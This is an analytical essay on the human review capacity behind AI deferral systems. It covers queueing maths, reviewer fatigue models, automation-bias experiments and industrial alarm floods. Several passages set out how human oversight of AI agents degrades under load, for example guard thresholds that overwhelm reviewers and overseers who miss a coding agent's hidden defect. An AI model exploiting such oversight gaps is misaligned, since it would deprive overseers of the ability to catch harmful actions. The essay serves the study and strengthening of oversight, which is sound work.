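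To avoid a backlog, the team would need 240 reviewers, or the 36 would have to finish each case in 27 seconds. *Queue & AI* (2026) states more generally that an overloaded workflow becomes stable only if the average human attention that arriving tasks demand falls below capacity. If an AI assistant cut each review from three minutes to one, utilisation during the shock would still be 2.2. The assistant would have to bring the average below 27 seconds, including the time people spend on cases where its output fails.

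### The overflow rules, applied

During the shock, the reviewers can examine 2,880 of the 19,200 deferred cases. The overflow rule determines what happens to the other 16,320. Suppose a fifth of these are bad cases that a reviewer would refuse, and the rest are good. Suppose also that the machine, if it had to decide, would let through a third of the bad cases and refuse a tenth of the good ones.

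| Overflow rule | Bad cases allowed | Good cases refused | Backlog after four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case waits | 0 | 0 | 16,320 |
| The system refuses it | 0 | 13,056 | 0 |
| The system allows it | 3,264 | 0 | 0 |
| The machine decides | 1,088 | 1,306 | 0 |

The table shows no mistakes for waiting only because it leaves out the harm of delay and assumes that reviewers are always right. Waiting also spreads the damage over the following week to cases unrelated to the shock, while the other three rules confine it to the four hours.

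The choice between those three depends on how bad it is to allow a bad case compared with refusing a good one. On these numbers, refusing everything does the least harm if allowing a bad case is more than about 11 times as bad, and allowing everything does the least harm if it is less than 0.6 times as bad. Between those values, the machine should decide, but only because it can still tell good cases from bad ones. If the shock reduced it to tossing a coin, its expected harm would be the average of the harm from refusing everything and the harm from allowing everything, so one of the blanket rules would always be at least as good.

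Many real systems limit how long a case can wait. *SARC* gives the example of an agent that may not place an order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves it. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the system denies the order. Cases ordinarily wait six seconds for one of the 36 reviewers, well within such a limit, but less than two minutes into the shock, a newly deferred case would already face a wait of more than 600 seconds.

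The usual practice of taking the oldest case first makes this worse. The oldest case is the closest to its time limit, which passes before the three-minute review is over. Nearly every review would finish too late to count, even though the reviewers never stopped working. This is easy to fix if someone plans for it beforehand. Reviewers can skip any case with less than three minutes left, or take the newest case first.

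### Why the flood looked impossible

A careful planner could study the team's records and conclude that 4,800 cases in an hour will never happen. If each of the 60,000 hourly decisions has an independent 1% chance of deferral, the hourly total has a standard deviation of

√(60,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 24 cases

The team can handle 120 more cases an hour than the average, a margin of five standard deviations. More than 720 cases should arrive in an hour only about once a century. A total of 4,800 is more than 170 standard deviations above the average, and no planner would spend money preparing for it.

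The arithmetic is fine, but a shared shock breaks its assumption of independence, as it did for the 1,000 machines in one control room. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, describe what changes when one random factor G, with an average of 1, multiplies the whole arrival rate. The variance of the number of arrivals becomes

Var(N) = λ + λ² · Var(G)

The first term is the independent noise that square-root staffing allows for. The second comes from everyone's rate moving together, and for a large operation it far exceeds the first. The spare staff must then grow in proportion to the load rather than with its square root.

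Even with this correction, the team would be far too small for a shock. Suppose one hour in a thousand is a shock hour, or about two four-hour shocks a year. The standard deviation rises from 24 to about 135. A planner who covers the average plus three standard deviations would hire 51 reviewers, but the shock needs 240. The standard deviation combines ordinary hours and shock hours, which are so different that it describes neither. The 15 extra reviewers would still cut the time needed to clear the backlog afterwards from 136 hours to 36.

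Hong and colleagues also studied calls to New York City's 311 information line on 96 weekdays in 2017. The variance in the number of calls per ten-minute period grew as the average to the power of 1.21, where independent calls would give a power of 1. By their formula, a centre with 100 times the load needs about 16 times the spare staff, compared with 10 under the square-root rule and 100 under full correlation. *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020) likewise warns that uncertainty about the arrival rate tends to make square-root staffing too optimistic. The New York figures come from ordinary working days, so they are evidence that demand is somewhat correlated even when nothing is wrong, but they don't show how large a shared shock might be.

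Efficient staffing also slows the recovery. Suppose there are 50,000 systems instead of 500, and the team follows the square-root rule. The work keeps 3,000 reviewers busy, and the rule adds only 60 more. On an ordinary day about a fifth of the cases wait, as before. After the same four-hour shock, though, the backlog is about 1.7 million cases and the spare capacity is only 1,200 cases an hour. The large team needs 58 days to recover, compared with less than six for the small team.

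### Requests that come back

A case can enter the queue more than once. A program that gets no answer may resend its request after a set time, and a customer who hears nothing may call and open a second case. If reviewers cannot tell that a request is a repeat, they spend as long on it as on a new one.

After the shock, the team has room for 120 extra cases an hour. Suppose 1% of the waiting requests produce a repeat each hour. With 16,320 waiting, that is 163 repeats an hour, more than the spare capacity, so the backlog grows even though the shock is over and the systems are deferring at their ordinary rate. A smaller backlog would slowly drain, but repeats reach 120 an hour when 12,000 requests are waiting, and beyond that the team can't recover without help. Repeats prolong the overload even when they are rare enough for the queue to drain. If 0.5% of the waiting requests produced a repeat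 each hour, starting when the shock ends, recovery would take about 228 hours instead of 136.

This is a strong reason to act early. A manager who borrows reviewers or refuses part of the backlog while it is still under 12,000 prevents a problem that the same effort might not fix a few hours later. Software can easily remove most of the problem by giving each case a number and attaching repeats to the existing entry.

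*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) includes a slower kind of feedback in its simulation of coding agents. The agents escalate more questions per completed piece of work as technical debt (flaws and shortcuts that make code harder to change) builds up. These extra requests come from the condition of the code, regardless of how long the queue is. A crisis could well produce both kinds of feedback, since a case that has waited for a day may have become harder.

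### When a shorter examination is the right one

The calculations above assume that each review takes three minutes. A sensible reviewer might speed up when thousands of people are waiting, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) analyzes when that is justified.

In their model, each arriving customer is one of two types, and the service provider doesn't know which. She runs imperfect tests one after another to find out, and every test delays everyone behind. After each result, she updates her belief about the customer. The best policy is to keep testing while that belief lies within a certain interval, where she is still too unsure, and to stop once it leaves. Under some further conditions, the interval shrinks as the line gets longer and as she completes more tests on the same customer. For example, she might want to be 95% sure when the waiting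 room is empty but accept 75% when it is full.

Congestion also makes the starting odds matter. The interval is narrower when customers are harder to tell apart beforehand, so under pressure the provider should stop testing the most ambiguous ones sooner. She should also sometimes decide against the test results. Suppose 10% of payments are fraudulent, and a check gives the right answer 80% of the time. After one result that points to fraud, the probability of fraud is still only 31%. An analyst with time to spare would run another check, but one who has to stop there should release the payment despite the result.

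The same reasoning applies to the 36 reviewers. Suppose a fifth of the deferred cases are bad and the system allows whatever nobody examines. In four hours, the team can give 2,880 cases a full three-minute review and stop all 576 bad ones. If a one-minute review catches 60% of bad cases, the team can examine 8,640 cases and stop 1,037 bad ones, nearly twice as many. If a 27-second review catches 20%, the team stops 768. If it catches less than 15%, the team stops fewer bad cases than it would with full reviews, even though full reviews leave most cases unexamined. The best length for a review therefore depends on how much a reviewer learns in the first minute, which an organisation would have to measure.

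A justified short examination is still different from rubber-stamping, because the one-minute review can end in a refusal.

Alizamir and colleagues describe what a reviewer ought to do. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory test of a similar model, in which people adjusted too little to the length of the line. They stopped testing too soon when few were waiting and they had time to continue, and they went on too long when the line grew. If reviewers behave this way in a crisis, they will spend too long on each case, whereas the usual worry is that they will rush. However, the participants were solving a decision problem under controlled conditions, which are very different from a crisis in which reviewers have been handling alerts for hours.

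### Reviewers who tire

Deferral rules whose threshold depends on the backlog treat reviewers who have just examined 200 cases as if they were as accurate as fresh ones. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its learning-to-defer system, FALCON, counts the cases the person has already taken in the session. Each deferral adds one to the count and so changes how much the next deferral is worth. The system learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer and limits on the share of cases it may defer.

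The simulated person's accuracy first rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₀)))

where n is the number of cases taken so far, n₀ is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets its steepness. In one of the curves that Zhang and colleagues give as examples, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches a peak of 100%, and ends at a floor of 70%. In a session of 200 cases, the peak would come at the tenth deferred case. Accuracy would be 85% at the 75th and 72% at the 100th.

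At three minutes a case, one of the 36 reviewers would reach her 75th case after three and three-quarter hours, near the end of the shock, but at 27 seconds a case she would reach it in 34 minutes. The curve is based only on the number of cases, so a hurried case counts as much toward fatigue as a full review. Hurried cases may be more or less tiring than full reviews, but the curve suggests that reviewers could lose accuracy from hurrying and from fatigue at the same time.

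Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections of images and report that it beat earlier methods at every level of machine involvement, including with simulated experts whose fatigue followed patterns absent from its training. The tests are good evidence that a system should use information about fatigue when it has it. They don't show how real reviewers tire, because all the experts were simulated using curves of this family. Two of the modelling assumptions also fit a crisis poorly. In the model, reviewers do not recover at all during a session and recover fully before the next one, but a 136-hour backlog would stretch over many shifts, with breaks and nights of poor sleep. The model also spreads a tired expert's mistakes randomly among the wrong answers, whereas a reviewer who rubber-stamps always errs towards approval.

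Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes fatigue work in that direction. He considers a coding agent that wants to run commands, edit files or deploy software. A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows the action if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise defers it to a person. In the simulation, the chance that the person catches a dangerous action at the nth review is

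r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − K))

K is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With K at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold and counted how many dangerous actions went ahead because either the guard or the tired reviewer allowed them.

| Reviews before fatigue (K) | Safest share of actions to defer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard defers everything |
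|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The set contains 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous. With K at 25, about 47 dangerous actions get through if the guard defers everything, compared with about 35 if it allows the safest-looking third.

This follows from the formula, in which an extra case at the start of the session gets a perfect review but moves every later case one place back. Once the session is long enough for the reviewer to reach the floor, those later cases together lose 0.8 of a review. Deferring the extra case is worthwhile only if it is at least 0.8 times as likely to be dangerous as the cases it displaces. A guard that sends the reviewer an obviously harmless command to approve leaves less attention for riskier commands that come later.

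Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the curve he assumed, which he did not fit to any real person. The 125 actions are few and weighted towards hard cases, and the labels are his judgements alone. When he had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three different reviewers, they agreed only moderately, and their majority matched his labels 74% of the time. He seems right to stand by the shape of the result, that danger rises again beyond some rate of deferral, but not by the percentages. With a reviewer who never tires, the same guard and actions led to the opposite advice. Turan had set the penalty for allowing a forbidden action at 50 times that for a false alarm, and deferring almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

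Much also depends on the guard's inability to refuse an action, since it can only allow or defer one. If it could refuse, it could reduce the reviewer's load without letting anything dangerous through, but some work would be blocked.

The values of K raise another doubt. On an ordinary day, each of the 36 reviewers examines about 133 cases in an eight-hour shift. Even with K at 50, Turan's formula puts them at the 20% floor from the 90th case onward. Either short breaks restore far more attention than the formula allows, or much routine review is already nearly worthless.

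## Experiments on people facing too many alarms or too little time

FALCON and Turan's simulation use assumed curves for how reviewers tire. Other researchers have tested real people, either by raising the number of alarms in a simulator or by having them judge images and puzzles under time pressure with advice from a machine. These experiments show how overloaded people behave from minute to minute, although no real plant or patient depended on their answers.

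### From one alarm in ten minutes to thirty

Researchers at Louisiana State University had people operate a simulated liquid pipeline and varied how often alarms went off. An alarm is similar to a deferral because automated equipment has detected something it can't settle and a person has to respond. David Strobhar and Craig Harvey describe two of the university's studies in *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, published in Chemical Processing. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned the studies to test industry guidelines, which classify fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset as manageable.

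In the first study, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), 39 students of engineering and construction management faced 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Each worked through ten scenarios, five with the alarms listed in order of time and five with them grouped by priority. Response times did not differ between 1 and 10 alarms but rose significantly at 20. Accuracy also varied with the alarm rate and the display. A 2015 journal article of the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute, the highest rate tested at which the students had not slowed down. They could have begun to slow anywhere between 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes, because the study tested no rate in between.

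The second study tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in hour-long runs, with 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, found a significant difference in response time between 25 alarms and 30. Strobhar and Harvey report that a queue began to form at 30.

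At 15 alarms every ten minutes, 19 seconds each comes to 285 seconds of work in every 600, so the operator is busy a little under half the time. At 30 alarms, 26 seconds each comes to 780 seconds of work in every 600, a utilisation of 1.3. The operator then falls behind by about seven alarms every ten minutes, and about 42 would be waiting after an hour.

This calculation treats the 26 seconds as working time. Strobhar and Harvey do not say whether the figure also includes the time an alarm spent waiting for attention. If it does, Little's law implies that 30 alarms per 600 seconds, at 26 seconds each, left an average of 1.3 alarms open at any moment, which is hardly a backlog. Their explanation favours reading the figure as working time, because they attribute the queue to the extra time operators needed to assess new alarms. Either way, 30 alarms is close to the most that one person can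 handle in 600 seconds, since even at 19 seconds each they would take up 570 of them.

Honeywell (2005) reports a much slower estimate of about 49 seconds per alarm, based on video recordings of operators handling upsets in simulator training. The same analysis suggests that operators should be busy for no more than 80% of the time. Under that limit, an operator could handle fewer than ten alarms in ten minutes at 49 seconds each, or 18 at 26 seconds each. Other duties may account for part of the gap. The Louisiana researchers deliberately left out the monitoring, paperwork and telephone calls of a real control room, so Strobhar and Harvey present their result as an upper limit.

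The students' exact times don't apply to other kinds of review. A bank analyst who needs ten minutes to review a payment can handle at most one every ten minutes. But the overall pattern may still apply. The students responded as fast at ten alarms as at one, and slowed badly when there were more. A manager who compares response times on quiet days and fairly busy days could see no difference and still be close to the point where a queue forms. The waiting-time formula for the 36 reviewers behaves similarly, with short waits until utilisation is nearly 1.

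### Which alarms people neglect

Both groups favored the important alarms at the expense of the others. At 20 alarms, the students responded faster to higher-priority alarms and gave up time on low-priority ones. The professionals responded to high- and medium-priority alarms in about the same time and spent less time on low-priority ones, where the queue would build up.

This is sensible triage, but it works only if the priorities are right and few alarms are important. In the professionals' runs, 5% of the alarms were high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. At 30 alarms, six would be high or medium. At 26 seconds each, those six would take 156 of the 600 seconds, so the shortage could fall entirely on the other 24. The students' alarms were split evenly among the three priorities, so 20 out of 30 would be high or medium, and they would take 520 seconds. A shared shock could easily shift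 the mix in this direction. If a hospital's systems mark most of their deferrals as urgent on the day of an earthquake, the staff can save little time by neglecting the rest.

Grouping the alarms by priority made the students significantly faster at 20 alarms. The professionals were also faster on average with the grouped display, and 80% of them preferred it, but the difference in their times was not statistically significant. Strobhar and Harvey suggest that the mix of priorities may explain this too. At a rate of 30 alarms, the professionals saw one or two high-priority alarms in ten minutes, while the students had seen about three at a rate of only ten. A sorted list is most useful when there are many important items to find. The professionals were tested at 30 alarms only with the grouped display, so they slowed down at that rate even with the list most of them preferred.

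The display can evidently be improved. *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response* (Datta, 2014) compared the two lists with a revised version of the grouped one. Thirty-one participants faced 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes, and on average they were fastest and most accurate with the revised list.

Experience made a difference only when there were more alarms. The professionals repeated part of the students' experiment, with 10 and 20 alarms on the same simulation. The two groups performed about the same at 10 alarms, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. Strobhar and Harvey report these comparisons as times, which don't show whether the faster responses were also more often right.

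If this holds for other kinds of review, it is a problem for an organisation that plans to move staff from other work to reviewing in an emergency. The borrowed staff would seem as good as the regular reviewers in a drill at ordinary volume, but might work at half the speed in a real emergency.

A more recent simulator experiment includes an alarm flood but does not isolate its effect. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mainly junior engineers from a master's programme, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three equipment failures. The alarm flood came only in the third, when the reactor was at risk of overheating and participants had to prevent a shutdown for 18 minutes. This failure was also the most complex, so a bad result could come from the flood or from the harder fault, and its measure of success differed from those used for the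 other two.

Amazu and colleagues wanted to know whether data that a plant already logs, such as how fast operators react and how many alarms they silence, can be used to predict when they will respond wrongly. A review team could use a similar warning sign to catch rubber-stamping.

### Machine advice against the clock

An operator who answers an alarm still has to work out what to do, but a person reviewing a deferred case can often just accept the machine's output shown on the screen, such as a fraud score or a coding agent's proposed command. Experimenters study this by counting how often people follow wrong advice.

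People often accept wrong AI suggestions even without time pressure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

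Distrusting a recommendation does not reliably stop people from accepting it either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. So the question is how much time pressure adds to this existing weakness.

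*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules that led from symptoms to medicines. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. Two countdown clocks created time pressure. One covered the whole session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, with no penalty for running over.

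In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each, either with the clocks or without them. Best answers scored 1 and inferior ones scored 0.5.

| | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks | Bad advice followed, no clocks | Bad advice followed, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
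| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the advice before answering, the clocks raised the share of bad advice they followed by 18 percentage points, a significant increase. Bad advice included recommendations of inferior medicines, which were easy to mistake for good ones. When people had to answer before seeing the advice, the increase was smaller, and Swaroop and colleagues call it marginal.

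The scores barely fell, because the AI was right more often than not and following it saved time. The AI alone would have scored 0.70 per puzzle. With advice shown first, unhurried people added 0.07 to that score and hurried people added 0.04. The hurried people got through nearly twice as many puzzles, so an hour of human work improved the total by about the same amount in both conditions (3.3 points without the clocks and 3.5 with them). These differences are small compared with the margins of error, but on these figures, hurrying reviewers spreads roughly the same amount of correction over more cases. The earlier queueing example assumed that a one-minute review would do much better than this.

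An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. The same participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks, and the share of bad advice they followed rose only from 51% without the clocks to 56% with them, which could be chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked against the clock stayed fast in later blocks without it, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Reviewers who learned to hurry during a crisis might also keep hurrying while they clear the backlog, although five-minute blocks are weak evidence about a week of shifts.

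People who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these heavy followers scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it.

Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, got nearly the opposite result. Everyone in their study answered before seeing the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, cutting the time before the first answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, and cutting the time to reconsider afterwards usually made them rely on it less. Both studies' results would make sense if hurried people keep whatever answer they already have, whether it is the AI's answer shown from the start or one they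 have already given themselves.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants decided whether faces matched with the help of a simulated facial recognition system, and the researchers compared their initial and final answers. Participants relied on the system more under time pressure. When the system was wrong, accuracy dropped by 31% of its initial level under low time pressure, 45% under medium and 44% under high. These differences between conditions were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a real difference.

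### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most participants in these experiments were not experts at the task, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, recruited 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images without AI and then, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round.

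Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so it matters in practice whether the figure is above or below that threshold. In 38 of the 560 judgements with AI (about 7%), an expert who had originally been on the right side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown, so the experts were no more likely to drop a correct judgement when they were hurried. However, their errors in these cases were larger, averaging 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. Over all the images, the countdown also made them give more weight to the AI's number and less to their own estimate.

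The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the share among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Thirty-eight cases are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of time pressure, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some experts may have crossed the threshold only because they judged the image differently the second time.

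On average, AI advice reduced the experts' error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Hurried experts with advice did better than unhurried experts without it, though the advised experts were seeing the images for the second time. Relying on an AI when time is short can therefore be the right response, provided that the AI is still good at the task. That is a poor assumption for deferred cases, which the AI passed to a person because its confidence was low.

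Reviewers may check less under load even if they are unbiased. In the model in *Queue & AI*, careful checking takes attention away from waiting work, and a longer queue means more work is held up by each check. The reviewer responds by checking only the drafts that look riskiest. She acts reasonably at every step, but when risky drafts become more common and more need scrutiny, the queue grows and she lets more drafts of moderate risk through unread.

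Effort can have a similar effect to time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) gives a plausible reason, familiar from survey research. People learn to avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions or demands for justification. Many review screens create the same incentive. If an analyst can release a payment with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, she has an incentive to approve it, which probably gets stronger as the queue gets longer.

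Removing the pressure would not guarantee a real examination. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Where a defect was hidden, their approval gave no assurance that the work was sound, yet an organisation that counts clicks, tests or minutes per case would have rated them as diligent.

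### Alarms that usually turn out to be false

People sometimes don't respond to a request at all. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton studied this in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995). Their participants worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants responded at a rate that roughly matched the percentage of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching.

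Checking the same share of alarms as are usually true is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. Suppose 100 alarms go off and 25 of them are true. A person who checks 25 at random will catch about six of the true ones and miss 19. If missing a true alarm is more than four times as bad as spending the time to check an alarm, she should check all 100. If it is less than four times as bad, she should check none. Checking 25 can be the best choice only if she doesn't have time for more.

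When an AI system asks for human review, a "true alarm" is a case that needed a person. Each needless question from a coding agent gives the programmer a reason to skip the next one. If one request in ten has been worth the interruption over the past year, probability matching predicts that people will answer about one in ten. In a crisis, far more of the requests may be necessary, but the people who receive them will still have the habits they formed in ordinary months. The experiment doesn't establish how quickly those habits would change.

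This is more dangerous with notifications than with assigned work, where unopened cases stay visible in the queue. A programmer who dismisses an agent's message, or an operator who silences an alarm, may leave no record that anyone checks.

### Errors that are rare

People who do look are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had participants search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who hardly ever find anything get used to answering "no" and stop searching sooner.

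Some crises would make bad cases rarer among the ones that reviewers see. Suppose that in an ordinary hour the bank defers 200 payments, of which 40 are fraudulent. After the earthquake, it defers 1,000 an hour, but most of the extra ones are honest and only 50 in total are fraudulent. The share of fraud has fallen from 20% to 5%. An analyst would then be more likely to miss a fraudulent payment that she opened, even if she had as much time for it as before. In a wave of fraud or a cyberattack, the share of bad cases might rise instead, and this effect would make reviewers less likely to miss one.

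*Flow-by-Flow* applies the same finding to better AI. As the output becomes more accurate, errors become rarer, people miss a larger share of them, and the cost of checking properly can go up. The paper cites Bastani and Cachon's analysis, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the cases to measure reviewers. This might also help reviewers stay vigilant, because they would find errors more often.

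Wolfe's participants searched for objects in pictures, which is a different task from reading a customer's history, as an analyst does. The effect probably applies most directly to quick visual checks, such as reviewing images on an online platform, and less directly to cases that take ten minutes of reasoning.

### Queues, stakes and cases without an answer key

The Louisiana operators worked through a queue without machine advice, while the pathologists and the players of the alien game had machine advice and a countdown but no queue. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases rather than from a countdown. The difference could matter a great deal, because a countdown only requires a person to finish the current case soon, while a person with a queue can see that every minute spent on that case delays someone else. In the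 laboratory test of diagnosis under congestion, participants did face a queue, and they reacted to it too little.

The limited evidence doesn't show that people are more careful with AI advice when a mistake has real consequences. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with higher stakes took longer to decide than participants with low stakes, but they tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. This result is only a trend, and the stakes in an experiment are much lower than a stranger's savings or a patient's life. Still, it suggests that thinking for longer doesn't necessarily make people more independent of the AI, and anxious reviewers may feel safer agreeing with it.

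The runs were also short. The alien game lasted 20 minutes and the longest alarm runs lasted an hour, while the 36 reviewers' backlog took 136 hours to clear. An operator who falls behind by seven alarms every ten minutes would have more than 300 waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. At that point he might work faster, ignore whole categories of alarms, or clear the screen. We can't tell which from an hour on a simulator.

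The experimenters also had to choose tasks with known right answers so that they could identify bad advice. The alien's rules determine the best medicine, and the tissue images came with cell counts that at least one expert had verified. In a crisis, the right answer to a deferred case is often unknown at the time, as with the pensioner's payment to a stranger. Approving that payment leaves the same record whether the reviewer thought for ten minutes or ten seconds, and it may be weeks before anyone can tell whether the approval was a mistake.

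## Alarm floods in industrial accidents and plant surveys

Long before AI systems began to defer cases to human reviewers, refineries and power stations had more alarms than their operators could answer. Investigators have reconstructed some of these alarm floods in detail, and engineers have spent decades trying to reduce them. Their records include conditions missing from an hour-long simulator session, such as floods that last all morning and operators who are also dealing with a fire.

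### Five hours at Milford Haven

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit, and operators shut the unit down. Of the units it supplied, only the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, kept running through the morning.

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion that followed and summarised its findings in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015), a review of alarm failures by the consultancy exida, adds detail about the valves. The upset interrupted the flow of liquid through two of the cracker's vessels. As the levels fell, the outlet valves closed automatically to stop the vessels from emptying. The operators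 restored the flow, but one outlet valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open.

Liquid kept entering that vessel and could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where a refinery burns off surplus gas. On the way it filled the knock-out drum, which catches liquid before it reaches the flame. Nobody responded to the drum's high-level alarm. The drum's outlet pipe then failed, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded roughly five hours after the trouble began.

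During those hours, an alarm arrived about every two or three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide by a former HSE inspector. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on. The pipeline operators in the Louisiana simulator took 19 seconds per alarm at their lightest load. At that speed, 275 alarms would take 87 minutes of work, but the two operators had 22 minutes between them. They also had to call the fire brigade, shut down the crude unit and keep the cracker running.

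The alarm display did little to help them choose. It showed most of the system's 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many were only informative, and did not distinguish the ones that were critical to safety.

HSE did not blame the explosion on alarm numbers alone. It also listed:

- poor maintenance of the plant and its instruments, including the valve that was shut when the control system indicated it was open
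- a modification to the plant that nobody had assessed for its consequences
- control screens that gave no overview of the process
- attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down

It is hard to say how much a quieter control room would have helped. With fewer alarms, somebody would probably have noticed the one from the drum. But the operators would still have had a false reading from the valve and no screen comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it. Fewer alarms would mainly have given them time to doubt the reading.

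### Three Mile Island, and a refinery in 2022

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania had faced a similar combination on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. A light on the panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the control room had no way to suppress unimportant alarms. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

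Emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have. The operators then cut back the flow because they believed the reactor had too much water, and about half of the core melted.

Alarm floods still happen, and one preceded a September 2022 fire that killed two employees at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* counts 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, or about 52 every ten minutes, and concludes that they contributed to delays and errors. As at Milford Haven, problems spread from one unit to others, and liquid overfilled several vessels. According to CSB, the refinery has since begun to measure floods daily and to review each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

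### Where the limit of ten in ten minutes came from

After Milford Haven, HSE commissioned a survey of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) presented the survey, which covered 15 plants and 96 control room operators. In 1999, with HSE's support, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published EEMUA 191, a guide that regulators in many countries now treat as good practice. It recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

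Two later standards built on the guide: ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation published in 2009, and IEC 62682, an international standard from 2014. The common definition of a flood, ten or more alarms in ten minutes for one operator, comes from ISA-18.2. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines a flood slightly differently, as starting above ten alarms and ending only when the rate falls below five. Its table of limits includes a target of less than 1% of the time in flood, or about seven hours a month. The same table lists a looser maximum of 20 alarms in ten minutes, which it attributes to EEMUA.

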